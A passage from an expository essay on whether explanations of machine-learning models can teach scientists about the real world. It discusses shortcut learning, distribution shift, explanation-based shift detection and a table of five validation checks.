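Here $f$ is the real process that turns inputs into outcomes, $h^*$ is the trained model that approximates it, and $g^*$ is the explanation, which approximates the model. Reliability, in this usage, describes how well $h^*$ approximates $f$, which means roughly how accurately the model predicts. Researchers test it by comparing predictions with outcomes. Faithfulness describes how well $g^*$ approximates $h^*$, and researchers test it by examining the model. Neither test covers how the real process produces its outcomes, so neither can show that the model arrives at its predictions in the same way.

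### What would success on new data add?

Oh and Jin discuss three cases, ordered from the narrowest to the widest range over which the model agrees with the world. In the first, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in 2021 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but heatmaps highlighted some regions that were not signs of disease, such as the image edges and the markers that label left and right. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the network's output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the heatmaps correctly showed that the network relied on the markers. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, where this was no longer true, the networks lost about half their performance.

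The predictions failed under this shift, but the explanations stayed faithful, according to Oh and Jin. A team that tested only faithfulness at the new hospitals would have missed the problem. Good predictions there would have been evidence against this particular shortcut.

A shortcut might work everywhere. In Oh and Jin's example, the way a patient is positioned for an X-ray might go along with the diagnosis at every hospital. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position would then make identical predictions for every available patient. Adding hospitals wouldn't distinguish the two models, but testing them on an ill patient positioned like a healthy one would. Researchers could create such a case by editing an image, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both options require them to already know something about the disease or about what might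 stand in for it.

A model can succeed on new data while still relying partly on a shortcut, so success is weaker evidence than Oh and Jin's account implies. They assume that performance drops wherever a shortcut stops working, which is true of a model that uses nothing else. A model that combines the shortcut with the real cause, as $f = 0.6a + 0.4b$ did in the previous section, can still predict correctly where the shortcut alone would give the wrong answer.

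A model that agrees with the real process on every possible input, and uses no shortcut, may still differ from that process in its internal steps. One network might add the levels of two genes and triple the sum, $3(x+y)$, while another triples each level and then adds them, $3x + 3y$. Both are perfectly accurate, but faithful explanations of their internal steps would differ, and at most one can match what the cell does. A scientist who believed the matching explanation would be right about the cell only by luck.

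The two networks have identical gradients, 3 for each gene. If the networks also match the cell in experiments that deliberately raise a gene's level, then raising either gene by one unit raises the outcome by three. So the argument works well against claims about internal mechanism, but less well against claims about how the outcome responds to changes in the inputs, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a system's structure. In practice this barely weakens their argument, because only experiments on the cell could establish that match.

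Oh and Jin maintain that the argument still applies when scientists build known structure into the model, as the designers of pathway networks do, because they have then supplied that structure instead of learning it from the model. The structure is also limited in detail. For example, P-NET's mask does not specify what each node computes from its genes.

### What the argument leaves standing

Scientists often trust instruments they don't fully understand. The philosopher Juan Durán's computational reliabilism extends this to algorithms. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises his view: we can be justified in believing the output of a process we can't inspect if there are good signs that the process is reliable, such as technical robustness, expert judgement and acceptance by scientific communities. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. A hospital may trust an accurate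 tumour classifier without knowing how it works, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't justify a belief about how tumours spread. Distribution shift limits even the trust in predictions, because the classifier's accuracy was established on patients like those in its training data.

In the same 2024 paper, Oh defends explanations as useful simplifications. Scientists learn a lot from models they know to be inexact, and Oh argues that they can learn from inexact explanations too, provided they state the limits and test the conclusions they draw. Oh's main example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreatic tissue. The best model focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than the beta cells that dominate most accounts of the disease. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and islets,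 the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After controlling for age, sex, body mass index, cohort and staining method, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

Direct tissue measurements are much better evidence than a heatmap, because the measured distances don't depend on the model. But they establish only an association, so the team's suggestion that fat cells affect the islets still needs an experiment. Oh also concedes that the paper gives no way to measure whether a simplification is good enough. This matters when the data shift, because a simplification that works for one population may fail for another, as Lakkaraju and colleagues found when they reused old explanations on new groups of people.

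The most common view is that explanations supply hypotheses. Oh and Jin borrow the philosopher Emily Sullivan's distinction between explaining how something could possibly work and explaining how it actually works, and they accept explanations of models as a source of the first kind. They add that even a hypothesis needs some support from outside the model. It should fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or be open to an empirical test. This requirement is easy to meet. P-NET's ranking of *MDM4* met it because researchers could test it by disabling the gene in a cell.

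Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, reach the same conclusion about a model's internal workings. They treat a mechanism found inside a model as a hypothesis about the outside world, because the model may use different computations from those that generated its data. They also list earlier mistakes that researchers can make, including assuming that a model uses all the information in its activity, such as the gravitational force that Liu and colleagues could read from their orbit models.

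Another mistake is to assume that the effect of disabling a component shows what that component normally does. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing normally, but permanently destroying it impaired their song only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream. In artificial networks, switching off a component can instead understate its role, because later components may partly make up for the loss. A precise account of what each component does is worth the effort because it yields predictions that an experiment can contradict.

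### Five checks

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What passing supports | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a shift | The model handles the new inputs much as it handled familiar ones | Whether the inputs still have the same relation to the outcome, and whether the explanations were right to begin with |
| Retrain several times | The explanation doesn't depend on chance in training | Errors that every retrained model shares |
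| Compare explanation methods | The result isn't a quirk of one method | Assumptions that the methods share |
| Score explanations on labelled outside data | The explanation is reliable there, in whichever sense the team scored | Places nobody has tested, and shortcuts that work in both places |
| Experiment on the system | Changing the highlighted feature changes the outcome under the conditions of the experiment | The steps in between, and other conditions |

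### Using explanations to detect a shift

A change in the data doesn't always affect a model. If a classifier ignores a gene, it makes no difference to the classifier that the gene is more active in new patients. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore look for changes in the explanations instead of the inputs. Their method needs no outcomes for the new data:

1. Train the model on familiar data, keeping some back.
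2. Compute attributions, such as SHAP values, for the data kept back and for the new data.
3. Label each list of attributions "familiar" or "new", and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Measure that classifier's AUC on attributions it hasn't seen. A value clearly above 0.5 indicates a shift that affects the model.
5. Inspect the second classifier to see which features' attributions changed the most.

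In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues changed only the correlation between two features, from 0 to 0.2. The outcome was the product of the features plus a little noise. Tests on each feature separately detected no change ($p = 0.33$ and $0.60$), but the same test on the SHAP values detected a change for both features ($p < 10^{-147}$).

This shift would also have shown up in the model's predictions. Both features average zero, so if the model has learned the product exactly, the SHAP value of each is $x_1x_2/2$, half the prediction.

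Two larger experiments compared the method with competing methods. In one, the team gradually raised the correlation between two simulated features. In the other, they used US income data and gradually raised the share of people from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The table shows the correlation between each signal and the size of the shift.

| Signal | Simulated shift | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
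|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations (their method) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on the inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Test on each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Explanations did well in both experiments, but monitoring the predictions did nearly as well. For the new group, the simple test on inputs was at least as good as the explanations, and Mougan and colleagues call that difference statistically insignificant. The correlations show that a signal rises steadily with the shift, but not how small a shift it can detect.

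Explanations are more clearly useful for locating the change. The team trained a model on Californian incomes from 2014 and applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The explanations changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most to the change.

The choice of second classifier also matters. In the model $f = 0.6a + 0.4b$, suppose half the patients at each hospital have the disease. If we treat the features as independent, their SHAP values are $(0.6, 0.4)$ or $(-0.6, -0.4)$ at the old hospitals and $(0.6, -0.4)$ or $(-0.6, 0.4)$ at the new one. A logistic regression can't separate these groups because it only adds up weighted SHAP values and both groups are symmetric around zero, so its AUC is 0.5. A decision tree can separate them perfectly by checking whether the signs match. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression in most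 of their experiments.

No version of the method can detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs don't change. For instance, a DNA model's explanations of *FLOWERING LOCUS C* are the same before and after prolonged cold.

A detected change also doesn't mean that the new explanations are wrong. A faithful explanation has to change if the model depends on different features for the new data, and a different mix of patients can change the average attributions. The method can show that the old explanations may no longer apply, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, stability or scientific agreement.

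### Does the shift do any harm?

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, try to find which changed features make the predictions worse. Their method pairs each new sample with a familiar one, choosing the pairs so that the total distance between partners is small. It then assumes that partners have the same outcome, $\hat y$. For any set of features $K$, it computes

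$$v(K) = L\big(f(x^{\text{new}}_K,\, x^{\text{old}}_{\text{rest}}),\; \hat y\big)$$

which is the estimated error when only the features in $K$ have their new values. Shapley values then divide the change in error among the features.

The team tested this on images with added blemishes, fog and similar corruptions. They reversed the change in some of the pixels and measured how well the scores matched the performance the model regained. The average correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, depending on the images and the corruption. Comparing a sample's SHAP values with its partner's gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.32, so a large change in an attribution was a weak indicator of harm to performance. In tables of data with missing values, a related score for the new method was 0.12 or lower in seven of eight tests. Decker and colleagues also warn that attributions computed on shifted data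 may be unreliable, citing earlier work on how sensitive attributions are to small changes.

Assuming that paired samples share an outcome makes sense for a dirty camera lens, because the dirt doesn't change what is in front of the lens, but not for a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros, which doesn't. After the database fault, estimating the model's performance by pairing samples gave an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for assuming that performance hadn't changed. When customers did listen less, pairing gave an error of 0.41, compared with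 0.12 for assuming no change.

Scientists face the same ambiguity when a gene appears less active at a new hospital, since either the patients or the sequencing machine may differ. Records of how the laboratory handled the samples can help identify the cause, but attributions alone can't.

### Retraining and comparing methods

Retraining shows which parts of an explanation the data determine. The data may determine the role of a group of features even when they don't determine the role of any single one. In the example of genes A and B, retrained networks may put their weight on different genes, but the two weights always add up to the same total, so the data support a claim about the pair. Hu and colleagues give a similar example from sparse autoencoders, where individual features can vary between training runs while the set of directions they cover together stays much the same.

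The retrained models are worth applying to the new data as well as the old. If their predictions for a patient diverge, training never determined a single explanation for that patient, and researchers can check this before anyone knows the outcomes. Agreement is less informative, as the P-NET networks trained on shuffled labels showed.

Comparing methods is most useful when they are likely to fail for different reasons. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients performed almost identically in the UK Biobank test, so comparing them would be less useful. When two methods disagree about the sign of a score, as the two versions of SHAP do in the two-feature example, a scientist has good reason to stop and find out which assumptions caused the disagreement.

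### Outside data and experiments

Researchers can score faithfulness and stability at a new site without knowing the outcomes there. They need those outcomes to check whether the model still predicts well, but outcomes alone are not enough to check whether its explanations agree with the science.

The choice of test sites matters as much as their number. Testing at ten more hospitals that position patients in the usual way wouldn't reveal that a model relies on positioning, but testing on one ward where every patient is positioned the same way might. So before collecting outside data, a team should list the shortcuts it suspects and look for sites where they would fail. If the model passes at those sites, that is evidence against the suspected shortcuts, but little evidence against any that nobody thought of.

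Of these checks, only experiments on the system can show that changing a feature changes the outcome. Yet only about 3% of the genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues mapped included laboratory validation. Even a successful experiment supports only a limited claim. The *MDM4* experiments, for example, are evidence that the tested cells need the gene, but they don't show that it makes tumours spread in patients or that P-NET ranked it highly for the right reason.

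To test the ranking, the team also needs to disable low-ranked genes. If a tumour's growth slows after disabling four of the five top genes, but also after disabling three of five randomly chosen genes, the ranking has added very little. To test whether the explanation holds outside the training distribution, the team would repeat both sets of experiments in cells unlike those that supplied the training data.

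A scientist who only wants a hypothesis doesn't have to run the earlier checks. An unstable explanation can still point to a gene that turns out to matter, and where experiments are cheap, testing the gene directly may be quicker than running the checks. The checks are most valuable when experiments are slow or expensive, or impossible, as they are for much of the climate.
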